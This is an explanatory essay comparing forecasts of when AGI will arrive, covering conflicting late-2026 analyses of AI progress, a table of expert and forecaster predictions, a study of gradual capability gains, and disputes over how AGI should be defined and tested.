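Two analyses from November 2026 gave conflicting evidence about the pace of AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes a METR investigation at Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and many forecasters shortened their timelines in response. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,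 Naam looks at how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

Both estimates could be right, because METR's comes from an index of benchmark results at one company and Naam's comes mostly from everyday work at another. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark, and models improve fastest on those tasks. An extrapolation is only as good as the link between the measured trend and the milestone. If AGI is defined by whole jobs, the messy work that Naam studied seems a better guide than benchmarks.

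### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast by | What has to happen | Date made | Median or stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2023 | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2023 | 2116 |
| AI researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
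| AI researchers | Every occupation is fully automatable | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Metaculus forecasters | Weakly general AI: four tests, including a video game | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | General AI system: four tests, including a model car | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Expert panel | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |
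| Superforecasters | The same | April–May 2026 | 2047 if before 2100 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks people can typically do | September 2026 | 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI; in January he defined it as all human cognitive capabilities | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |

The forecasts for 2030 or earlier come from people who work on AI or follow it closely, but most of these forecasts are also for easier milestones. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference from the later forecasts is due to optimism. To find out, someone would have to ask all of these forecasters about the same milestone.

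### Whether a gradual crossing has a date

All of these forecasts assume that AGI will arrive at some particular time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI improves in sudden leaps on narrow groups of tasks or steadily across many. Experienced workers evaluated AI's output more than 60,000 times, on over 6,000 text-based work tasks, and the results showed little sign of leaps. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

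That is about 8 percentage points a year. At that pace, raising the pass mark by 10 points delays the crossing by 15 months, and a 3-point measurement error shifts it by four or five months either way. A gradual crossing can therefore be dated to within a year or so, if everyone accepts the tasks and the pass mark beforehand. Mertens and colleagues project 88 to 97 per cent success on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a quality that is only just sufficient. With a pass mark of 90 per cent, the crossing could come before or after 2030, and a higher standard of quality would push it later.

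Trends in average scores are little help in forecasting when machines will meet a definition that requires every ability, because the date may depend on one missing ability, such as lasting memory.

The forecast date also depends on which systems count. Metaculus requires a public announcement, and the Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercial product. But OpenAI got its Navier–Stokes result from an internal model that was more capable than the one it was selling. A company could therefore have an AGI for months before the system met either requirement.

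People disagree even about whether the threshold has already been crossed. The software researcher Matuschak considers GPT-4, from 2023, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI". In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent said such a system already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 19.4 per cent expected it in three to five. The sample is small, but these researchers disagreed despite having the same definition and the same machines to judge.

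Legg's proposed test would at least give a crossing date that sceptics had tried and failed to disprove. A system would first have to pass tests of every typical human cognitive task. Teams with full access to the system's details would then spend months looking for a weakness, and if they found none, it would count as AGI. The verdict would come months after the crossing, and by then the developer might well have replaced the system.
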